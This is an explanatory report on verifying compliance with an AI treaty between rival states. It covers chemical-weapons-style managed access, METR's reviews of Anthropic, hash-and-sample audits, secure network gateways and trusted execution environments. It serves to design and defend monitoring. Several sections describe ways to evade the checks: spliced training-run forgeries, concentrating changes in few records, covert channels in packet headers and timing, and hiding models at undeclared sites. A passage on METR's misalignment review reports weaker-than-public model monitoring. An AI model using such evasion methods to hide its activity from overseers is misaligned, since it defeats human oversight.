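The historical evidence is mixed. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had made inspections unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles, which by then sat in silos and no longer looked like space rockets. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better monitoring helped produce an agreement, contrary to Daley's pattern. But Daley is mainly concerned with data that the Prover has to hand over, and satellites don't need the observed state's permission.

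Daley's argument about domestic politics is better supported. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. But demands for access can fall too. The United States gave up "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the 1980s. Mutual inspection limits the cycle Daley describes, because a government that asks for more access also has to grant it, and its own military and companies will object.

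Daley proposes what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He says this would slow the cycle without ending it, and that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. His argument favours designs that give the Verifier less detail, such as only a yes-or-no answer, because the Verifier would then have much less to reanalyse when better software became available than if it held years of detailed records.

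### When spies already see much

Inspection exposes little, however, if the rival's spies already know most of what inspectors would see. In Coe and Vaynman's model, openness harms the Prover only through what it adds to the Verifier's own intelligence. In the sensitive-site example, suppose spying alone gives a 30 per cent chance of detection, and only inspections beyond that level reveal anything new. At 70 per cent detection, the Verifier's temptation is then 20 points instead of 40, and an agreement becomes possible between 60 and 70 per cent detection.

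The reply is convincing for the location and approximate power use of a large data centre, which satellites can observe anyway. It is less convincing for what happens inside, because a rival that could steal a model may not have done so, and regular inspections without privacy tools could give that rival every new version.

Inspection also exposes some states more than others. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors reveal less new information about an open society, where the press reports on public affairs and private firms run the relevant sites. During the Cold War, this made the United States keener on inspections than the Soviet Union was. The American advantage is less clear with AI, because American firms keep their best models secret while leading Chinese firms publish many of theirs.

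If spies could see everything, inspectors would be unnecessary. The reply matters most where spies can learn a state's secrets but cannot establish whether it is complying. AI may often be such a case, because a rival that had stolen the declared model's weights would still not know whether an untested model was running at the same site.

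## Managed access: limiting what human inspectors see

When spies can't tell whether a state is complying, inspectors have to visit the site. Managed access is inspection under negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, touch and take away. The most detailed rules for it are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and covers almost every country. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors and the inspected state negotiate how much access inspectors get to each place. The state must allow as much access as it can. It may take measures to protect national security, but may not use them to hide a violation.

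### A challenge inspection step by step

Most inspections under the convention are routine visits to sites that a state has declared. A challenge inspection follows an accusation by another member. It can take place at any facility, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The accuser marks the site on a map and names the rule it thinks the other state has broken. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, then sends a team that cannot include nationals of either country. The inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.

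The two sides first settle the perimeter. The accuser's line must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can propose a different line, which must enclose the accuser's whole area and should stay close to it. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's line stands. This can keep inspectors further from the buildings, but only briefly, because the state must let them inside the accuser's line within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In the meantime, the inspectors film and log the vehicles that leave. They may examine these vehicles under managed access, but may not search people or private cars.

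Before the inspectors go in, staff brief them on the layout and point out sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors draw up a plan that starts with the least intrusive checks. The state may then clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the analysis reveals nothing else about the plant's products. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

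The state can also ask for random selective access, in which the inspectors enter only a fixed number of buildings or rooms of their choice. This makes them less certain to find a violation. In the running case, suppose the 200,000 chips fill 100 halls and the Prover has packed undeclared chips into five of them. Inspectors who count the chips in 20 randomly chosen halls have a 68 per cent chance of entering at least one of the five. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to enter 45 halls. The method also works only if the Prover learns the inspectors' choice too late to move anything.

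A state that refuses full access has to make every reasonable effort to address inspectors' suspicions in another way. It might let them look into a room from the doorway. If they suspect that a covered vessel makes nerve agent, the state could uncover one side to show that no pipes lead into it. The inspectors decide whether that is convincing, and their report describes how far the state cooperated.

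The inspectors also may not look for unrelated information or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. A separate annex covers confidentiality and, according to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, has the same legal force as the treaty's main text.

### How well the rules have protected secrets

Nobody knows how well the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules would work in a serious dispute. The convention took effect in 1997, and by 2021 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. Britain practised such inspections at its own military sites before the treaty was complete and concluded that managed access could protect the secrets there. But Britain was inspecting itself, so the exercises didn't test the rules against inspectors who might be spies.

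Routine inspections have a much longer record. OPCW inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants, and the industry still accepts them. This record and the trial visits that governments reported during the biological weapons talks are good evidence that companies can tolerate inspection. They are weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a firm that saw its process in use at a foreign competitor would struggle to trace it to an inspector's visit years before.

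In addition to managed access, the United States lets its president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The president has this power under the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's Verification Annex does not give it to any state.

Nuclear researchers built the limit into the measuring instrument itself. The radiation from a warhead reveals what it contains and something about its design, so no nuclear state wants a foreign inspector to read the full measurement. An information barrier encloses the detector and a simple computer in a sealed case. The computer checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium and whether it holds more than an agreed amount, and lights a green or red lamp to show the result. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such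 instruments between 1996 and 2002. Both sides have to trust the same box, but the owner of the warhead fears that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show green.

### Managed access in a data centre

The Verification Annex allows a state to cover computers, among other things, during an inspection. That makes sense at a chemical plant, where computers are incidental, but inspectors go to a data centre to see the computers. An AI agreement would need to let states hide less, and four measures seem the most natural ways to adapt the Annex's rules.

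An inspector can read the program in a guarded room, on a computer with no network connection. The inspector leaves phones outside, and the Prover checks any notes before the inspector takes them out. American courts order similar arrangements when software companies sue each other. The inspector can look for a prohibited training method or a missing filter this way, but also needs proof that the code in the room is the code that ran on the chips. A hash of the code taken when the program started could provide that proof.

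In a **supervised interview**, inspectors question engineers while an official of the Prover listens and can stop an answer. Contradictions between two engineers' accounts might expose an undeclared project. The official prevents careless disclosures, but also makes it harder for an engineer to admit a violation. Private interviews would probably produce franker answers but reveal more about methods unrelated to the agreement.

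**Inspecting the wiring without the data.** With the screens off, inspectors follow the cables to see which chips are connected and whether any line runs to an undeclared building. They learn the layout of the site and perhaps something about how the developer splits a model across chips, but they never see the contents of a chip's memory and cannot tell from the cables which model is running.

**Keeping AI data centres away from secret installations.** An inspector can reach a stand-alone data centre without passing a weapons laboratory, but states would have to plan for this years ahead. In the running case, an intelligence service rents part of the site, and the Prover could move that work elsewhere before the first visit. But the new site would also have AI chips. The agreement would have to either open it to inspection, which would again bring inspectors close to secret work, or exempt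 it, which would let the Prover run an untested model there. Weapons that carry their own AI chips raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure protects the five kinds of secret.

| Measure | Weights | Algorithmic secrets | Training and user data | Size and layout of computing | Uses of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded reading room | Well | Badly | Well | Fairly well | Fairly well |
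| Supervised interviews | Well | Partly | Well | Partly | Partly |
| Wiring inspection | Well | Partly | Well | Badly | Fairly well |
| Separate siting | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Well, for work moved off the site |

These measures protect model weights well because none requires an inspector to handle a copy of the weights. For the same reason, inspectors cannot use these measures to check whether the model passes its tests.

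The chemical rules also depend on evidence being slow to move. To remove 10,000 undeclared chips from the site, the Prover would have to load about 1,250 eight-chip servers onto lorries, and inspectors at the gates would film them. An untested model is much easier to hide. The Prover could shut it down and erase it long before the 108 hours were up, and an engineer could carry the only remaining copy home on a portable drive, past inspectors who have no right to search people. A visit at short notice is therefore a reasonable way to count chips, but it can't establish what those chips were running last week. To establish that, inspectors need records that were made at the time and that the Prover could not have altered since.

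### What inspectors can carry out in their heads

Confiscating phones and checking notes stops inspectors from removing large files, but not from remembering a short method. Choosing the inspectors carefully helps only a little. To judge whether a training program breaks a rule, an inspector has to understand it, and anyone who understands it will also recognise a valuable trick. A less expert inspector with a checklist would take away less but would also be easier to fool. The OPCW's rule against nationals of either side removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a neutral expert could still talk to one of the rivals now or take a job with one later.

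Showing inspectors only a sample of the code has a similar drawback. If they read a random 5 per cent of the files, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular secret or violation that sits in a single file. Sampling works better against violations that leave traces in many files. If there are traces in 60 files, inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, while the chance of seeing a particular one-file secret is still 5 per cent. A Prover that knows this will try to keep its violation in as few files as possible.

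The wording of the agreement may matter more than any of these precautions. If it bans certain training methods, inspectors have to read about those methods. The rule in the running case concerns which models are deployed, so inspectors could check much of it without seeing the training code. They would still need to examine the software that serves the model, which may contain secrets about how to run models cheaply. Some researchers propose replacing the human inspector with an AI system whose memory the two sides could erase afterwards.

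### Outside reviews of Anthropic in 2026

The closest equivalent to managed access at a leading AI company is the work of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets outsiders study the material and publish their conclusions.

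METR's largest review of this kind examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included figures on training and compute, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests and that METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself.

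METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can follow the part of the argument based on test scores, which gives a rate of 1.9, but Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis move it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. The reasons for settling near two therefore matter a good deal, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

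The terms gave readers some protection by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Restricted access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. The company's early-warning threshold concerned this kind of acceleration. After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models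 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

A smaller review in October dealt with misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review know that the examples lowered the reviewers' opinion of the monitoring, but have to trust METR's judgment of how much the examples should matter.

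Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considered five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property, and METR thought that publishing the passages would add little to public understanding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Redactions probably mattered more later because the question was how fast a company's research is moving. The best evidence of that is the company's training and compute figures, which are exactly what a competitor would like to have. A chemical plant can cover a secret machine and still let inspectors test for nerve agent, but Anthropic had no comparable way to separate the evidence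 from the secret.

### Who is allowed to see the evidence

The redactions soon caused a dispute with the British Parliament. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day in a letter of the same title that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material, but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

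Governments in an AI agreement could have the same argument with an inspectorate. If the Verifier sends its own officials, they can brief their government privately, so it matters little how much is published. If a neutral body inspects and may report only whether the Prover complied, the rival government, like METR's readers, has to judge the finding without seeing the evidence. It might accept a finding of compliance from a body with a long and accurate record. It would have more trouble acting on a finding of violation, because imposing sanctions usually means persuading allies and a domestic audience who have not seen the evidence either.

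METR's reviews are a weak test of inspection between rivals because each side had reason to trust the other. METR does not build competing models, so it had little use for Anthropic's methods and would have lost future access by leaking them. A rival state's inspector would work for a government that badly wanted those methods. METR was also not looking for a project that the company was determined to hide. Anthropic supplied the records and could decline requests, and a developer could have used both powers to deceive its reviewers. White's letter says that Anthropic broadly agrees with the findings, whereas states caught breaking an agreement usually do not.

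Anthropic refused to show a committee of a friendly country's parliament what it had shown METR, so it would be very unlikely to volunteer the same material to inspectors from a rival. A treaty could require it to, but its government would then have to accept the risk on the company's behalf. The work was also slow, taking two and a half people eleven weeks (about 27 person-weeks) to address one main question at one willing company.

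Thieves can also gain access through reviewers. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive. An inspectorate with files on several countries' data centres would attract more capable attackers, so there is good reason to copy the chemical inspectors' rule against keeping irrelevant information.

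## Recording activity as hashes and opening only a sample

Commit-then-challenge lets the Verifier rely on records of a site's past activity without holding them. While the site runs, equipment records its activity, hashes each record and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the records. Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes, and the Prover must produce the matching records in a protected setting such as a jointly secured facility. Machines there hash the records again, re-run the work described in them and report whether the hashes and results match. Zero-knowledge proofs may one day remove the need to open the records.

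The Prover must hand over all the hashes before the Verifier chooses its sample. If the Verifier named the sample first, the Prover could prepare honest records for the sample and invent the rest. Once the Verifier holds all the hashes, it is too late for the Prover to change any record. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), computer scientists have long used the same approach to catch remote computers that skip assigned work.

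### Hiding and binding

A commitment must be binding, meaning the Prover cannot later open it to show different data, and hiding, meaning the Verifier cannot work out the data from it. SHA-256 hashes are binding in practice, but they don't prove that the committed data is true. A Prover that writes its own logs can invent a record and hash it, and only re-running the work would expose the invention.

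A hash hides data only if the data is hard to guess, and a language model's answers can be almost as easy to guess as the word "hello" in the earlier example. They consist of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 200,000, and a chatbot often sends each token in its own packet of data. Cankaya and colleagues point out that if a device hashed every packet separately and the rest of the packet was predictable, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and use the resulting table to read the site's answers.

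If the Prover attaches a secret random value of, say, 256 bits to each record, the Verifier has to try about 10⁷⁷ values to test a single guess about a record's contents. The fastest hashing chip that Cankaya and colleagues consider computes about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes a month. Each record needs its own random value, because if the Prover reused one, identical records would have identical hashes, and opening one record would reveal the value that protects the others.

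Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing more text at once instead. They calculate that one such chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together. That should protect ordinary conversations. Length gives no protection when the Verifier already has a good guess at the whole record, such as a leaked document it suspects the site produced, so random values are safer in that case.

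### How many records to open

Re-running every record would take a second site about as large as the first, so the Verifier has to sample. Let p be the share of records that are false and k the number that the Verifier picks at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of being genuine, and the chance that all k are genuine is (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

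1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the Verifier checks 3,200, it has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The chance that it misses them all is 0.999^3,200, or about 4 per cent.

| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
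| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so checking 3,200 works as well for ten billion records as for a million, just as an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a larger country. However, the same percentage of hidden work is a larger violation at a larger site. In the running case, 0.1 per cent is the output of 200 chips.

Sampling is good at finding large-scale violations, such as the wide deployment of an untested model, but very poor at finding a single forbidden job. If one record in a billion is false, 3,200 checks have about one chance in 300,000 of finding it. Repeated sampling helps if the Prover keeps cheating. If 0.01 per cent of records are false each month, one month's 3,200 checks have a 27 per cent chance of finding one, and twelve months of checks raise the chance to 98 per cent.

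A Prover with 0.1 per cent false records would have had only a 4 per cent chance of producing a clean sample, but a clean sample does not mean that the Prover is 96 per cent likely to be honest. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that this assurance is enough against a state that wants its cheating to stay secret, because it has to escape detection every time. Such a state will refrain if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. In the earlier example with invented numbers, cheating stopped being worthwhile at a 60 per cent chance of detection, which takes 916 checks if 0.1 per cent of the records are false. The argument does not apply to a state that is ready to break the agreement openly.

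### What the formula assumes

The Verifier can only sample activity that was recorded. If an untested model's answers leave the building through a cable whose traffic isn't recorded, every record in the pool may be genuine and every check will still pass.

The formula also counts records without considering how much computing each one covers. If one record could cover a week's work on 10,000 chips, the Prover could fit a serious violation into a single false record. An agreement would have to limit how much computing a record can cover, or have the Verifier pick records that cover more computing more often.

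These probabilities also assume that a check always recognises a false record. If it does so only half the time, 3,200 checks have an 80 per cent chance of detecting 0.1 per cent misreporting, instead of 96 per cent. If the Prover has a forgery that always passes, no number of checks will help. Baker and colleagues describe one that comes close, in which the Prover joins pieces of several training runs and presents them as one run. Each piece replays correctly and only the joins are wrong, so a random sample will probably miss them. They propose running a test that needs little compute on every segment, as well as re-running a few segments.

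Jin and colleagues built a system of this kind, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to train a model further but may not see its weights. The company divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps, and gives the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. The customer later chooses some blocks, and a protected part of a processor recomputes them. On models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, recording slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent. The records for just 2,048 training examples took up 131 to 304 gigabytes, so recording a leading developer's whole training run this way would take an enormous amount of storage.

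Jin and colleagues calculated that checking 5 per cent of the blocks would give a 99 per cent chance of catching a company that skipped half the training steps. If a company altered a tenth of the parameters in a single step, checking half the blocks would give only a 50 to 75 per cent chance of catching it, depending on block size. A company trying to avoid detection would therefore concentrate its changes in as few blocks as possible. The researchers also advise customers to wait until training has finished before checking any blocks, because early checks may show the company which kinds the customer prefers to check.

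Their experiments also show why a false record can be hard to recognise. Different processors round numbers differently, so a replay rarely matches exactly and the check has to allow for some error. When they checked inference in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, honest rounding errors were about as large as some deliberate manipulations. A more precise format made the rounding errors at least a thousand times smaller, which left a clear gap between them and the manipulations.

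Honest records may also fail to replay, and Cankaya notes that a mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. If one honest record in a thousand failed, 3,200 checks would produce about three failures on average. A Verifier that treated each failure as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but one that routinely excused three would let a Prover hide cheating among the excused failures. The two sides need to measure the normal failure rate beforehand and agree how to investigate a mismatch.

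### A device that hashes a data centre's traffic

Complete records are easier to get if the Prover does not write them. One alternative is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. The German stock exchange uses taps to record and time-stamp trades. In a data centre, taps can sit on the cables between the chips or on the few cables that connect the site to the outside world.

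The internal cables reveal more about what the chips are doing, but they carry far more data. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single internal tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only a sample. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the initial cost of internal taps at about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's cost, and that of boundary taps at less than 0.01 per cent.

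Cankaya and colleagues placed their Secure Gateway Device, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, at the site's boundary, where all traffic in and out passes through it. It usually sits just inside the point where the site removes the encryption used on the internet, so it handles readable text.

A packet carrying part of an answer from the chips to a user contains text and a header with addresses and several values that the sending computer may choose freely. A Prover could hide information in those values, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers and keeps a table for routing replies. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule. A processor that the Verifier relies on hashes the packet's contents together with those of neighbouring packets. The packet then continues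 to the user, and the hash goes to the Verifier along a separate optical fibre.

Whichever side chose the random numbers alone could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them jointly with an electronic coin toss. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it. After both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them. If the Prover's bits are 0110 and the Verifier's are 1010, the result has a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1100. The commitments prevent either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side picks at random.

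The Prover has good reason to distrust the processor, which belongs to a rival, the Verifier, and reads all the Prover's traffic. The fibre to the Verifier therefore has a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light into two beams and sends one to the Prover. The Prover has the original data, so it can recompute every hash and check that nothing else has left. The hashes also pass through a timing device that the Prover controls, which stops the processor from signalling through tiny delays. A second splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the Verifier's processor, so the Prover cannot alter the hashes undetected.

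The nuclear information barriers of the 1990s needed a box that both sides trusted. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on one because no single technique can show that a capable state hasn't tampered with a chip. In their design, each side trusts only its own processors and monitors the other's. The parts that both sides have to trust, such as the splitters, do no computing and are simple enough to inspect.

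However, watching for leaks protects the Prover less than blocking them. Seven hashes contain 1,792 bits, enough to carry the 200-character method from the earlier table. The Prover might discover such a theft only after the method had leaked, unless its timing device held back each hash until the Prover had recomputed it.

If all the parts work, the Verifier learns only the hashes and when each one arrived. The Prover learns nothing new until the Verifier challenges a hash, and the Prover then uses an index to find the matching data. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens are sent one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the Prover must submit both requests to reproduce it. Covering more packets with each hash leaves fewer hashes to store but more work to re-run. If one hash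 covered a whole month, the two sides would have to replay the whole month to check it.

### Cost and readiness

For a site with 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the Prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The Verifier would need 200 petabytes if the device hashed every packet separately, or 2 petabytes if it hashed packets in groups of 100. The 200,000-chip site in the running case would need twice as much storage.

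These estimates are deliberately high because they assume that every token is sent and stored with about 200 bytes of packaging. Compression and better packaging could cut the total by several orders of magnitude. Baker and colleagues, who count only the text itself, estimate that storage costs at most about 0.01 per cent as much as processing the data. Storage is therefore unlikely to be a serious obstacle for inference, unlike for AFTUNE's detailed training records.

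The gateway is still a specification, and nobody has tested a complete one. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,500 times slower than one typical cable at the edge of a data centre. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans headers at full speed, but for a single owner who trusted it. Making such equipment work between two hostile states would be new, and Cankaya and colleagues want security specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

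### What hashing leaves exposed

Even if a hash reveals nothing about the data it covers, its existence reveals that there was activity. If the device produces one hash for every 100 packets, the Verifier can count the hashes and see how busy the site is, including any burst of activity on the night of a military operation. Producing one hash per fixed interval, regardless of traffic, would hide the volume, but the activity covered by a hash from a busy interval would take much longer to replay.

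The Prover also has to keep data that it might otherwise delete. An archive of every user's conversations would attract thieves and conflict with some customers' zero-retention arrangements. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the archive, keeping it for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own records. The Verifier could also pick its sample soon after the hashes arrive and let the Prover delete the rest. But if the Prover learns the choice while the site is still running, it may change what it does next.

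Early deletion could also weaken deterrence. Baker and colleagues point out that states could save programs and re-examine them once better methods exist, which might deter a Prover whose forgery passes today's checks. Daley worries about this possibility because future software might find secrets in old records as well as violations. Under commit-then-challenge the records stay with the Prover, so an agreement could require the Prover's consent for new tests, but a Prover with something to hide would refuse.

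The hashes in this design cover only what crosses the boundary, so chips inside could run an undeclared job undetected by the device if the results stayed inside or were disguised when sent out. An untested model that served many users would have to send its answers out, and those answers would not match a replay of the declared model. But if replays are inexact, the check must tolerate small differences, and the Prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues consider this hidden channel by far the largest remaining gap. Exact replay would close most of it, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a large commercial model's answers repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

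The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables, so guards and cameras have to watch for hidden cables and portable drives. If the Prover runs the untested model at a second, undeclared site, the hashes from the first site will all be genuine and won't reveal it.

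## Confidential computing: running secret models inside hardware that reports what it runs

Confidential computing would use a site's chips to show what they are doing, which traffic records made at the site's boundary do not show. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip designed to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software it has loaded in the TEE. Cloud companies already sell this protection to customers who want to rent a computer without letting its owner read their data. In an AI agreement, a Verifier could use attestations to learn which model a machine runs without seeing the model.

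### From the factory key to the decrypted weights

The process starts in the factory, where the maker fuses a secret signing key into each chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software on the machine ever has access to this key. The maker also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from one of its chips. Without the certificate, a signature would show only that somebody had a key (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

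The computer then measures its software as it starts. A small program in permanent memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads the operating system, and the operating system loads the application. Before each program takes over, the computer hashes it and combines the hash with a value in a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a program loaded later cannot hide a change to the operating system. NVIDIA's AI chips also run only firmware that the company has signed.

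While the application runs, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The operator's software still moves the data, but has access only to the encrypted form. The AI chip is a separate device, so it and the processor agree on a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a tag on each message exposes any alteration, and a counter at both ends exposes an old message that is sent again. The operator can still see when the program uses its memory and how much data moves.

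To get an attestation, a remote party sends the machine a new random number. The machine returns a signed report containing that number, the final register value and its firmware versions. The random number stops the operator from passing off an old report as a new one. The remote party checks the signature and compares the register value with the one the agreed software should produce. The remote party also has to check a separate report from the AI chip.

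The model's owner stores the weights on the machine in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. A key server sends the key straight into the protected memory only after the hardware's reports pass the check. According to NVIDIA, this means the machine's host never has the model in readable form. If the owner released the key earlier, the weights would be readable for a time in an environment that nobody had checked. The check usually happens once, when the machine starts, and adds no delay to individual requests.

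### Attestation in the running case

Suppose the two states have agreed on a short, public program for serving models. When a server starts, this program loads the weights, hashes them and includes the hash in the attestation. The Verifier can send each server a random number and compare the hash in the reply with the hash of the tested weights, which it already holds. If the hashes match and the hardware works as its maker promises, the server has loaded the tested model.

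The Verifier learns the identity and firmware version of each chip, the hash of the program and the hash of the weights. It doesn't see the weights, the users' requests or the answers. This check also gives users more privacy than commit-then-challenge, because it doesn't require the Prover to store their conversations.

Holding back the decryption key achieves less here than in a rented data centre, because the Prover owns both the weights and the machines. It can keep an unencrypted copy of the weights and run it on other chips, whatever the rules for releasing keys. Holding back the key is more useful for protecting the Verifier's secrets. If the Verifier wants to hide its test questions so that the Prover can't train the model to pass them, it can send them encrypted and release the key only to a machine whose attestation shows that it will run the test and return a score.

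The serving software is a harder problem because the Verifier has to know what it does, but the Prover may want to keep parts of it secret. Gloria Z asks whether those parts can stay private without preventing a proper audit, and leaves the question open.

One compromise would be to publish a small outer program that runs the secret part in a sandbox, without access to the network or the disk. The Verifier would read only the outer program. If the secret part could be any size, it could contain a whole second model and ignore the declared weights. An agreement that capped it at 50 megabytes would rule out a terabyte model, but not smaller tricks, such as adding a hidden instruction to every user's request.

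The Verifier also has to know that the program on the machine was compiled from the source code the Verifier read. The usual method is to compile the source again and compare the hashes, but Gloria Z notes that small details of the build process often make the two results differ. This method also fails when the source is secret.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) offers a way around this second difficulty. It runs a public checking program on confidential software, data or models inside a TEE and signs a certificate of the result. It creates a new signing key for each certificate and includes the public key in its attestation, so a third party can check the certificate after the TEE no longer exists. The certificate could show that a secret program came from a known build process, or that a model had a particular score.

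The system can also record where a computation took place and how much energy it used, though Akkus and Rimac present these two functions only as proofs of concept. They assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware. They also assume that the owner of the confidential material does not collude with whoever runs the service, but in the running case the Prover would be both the owner and the operator.

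### Services that already use it

Apple has built one of the largest systems of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using AI chips from NVIDIA, processors from Intel and a security chip from Google.

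Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several precautions that an AI agreement could copy. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system and publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. For parts that could leak users' data, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent makers. Apple also does not rely on confidential computing alone, and treats everything from the firmware to the application as a possible threat to its users. But Apple alone decides which software its devices will accept, and neither state in an agreement would want to give the other that power.

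Meta's messaging service WhatsApp uses protected virtual machines for AI features. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits, in an audit, particularly emphasized the problem of incomplete measurement. A program can have the right hash and still behave differently if the operator starts it with different settings, so the attestation has to cover those settings too. The company Tinfoil includes a settings file in the measurement, and the first program to run enforces those settings.

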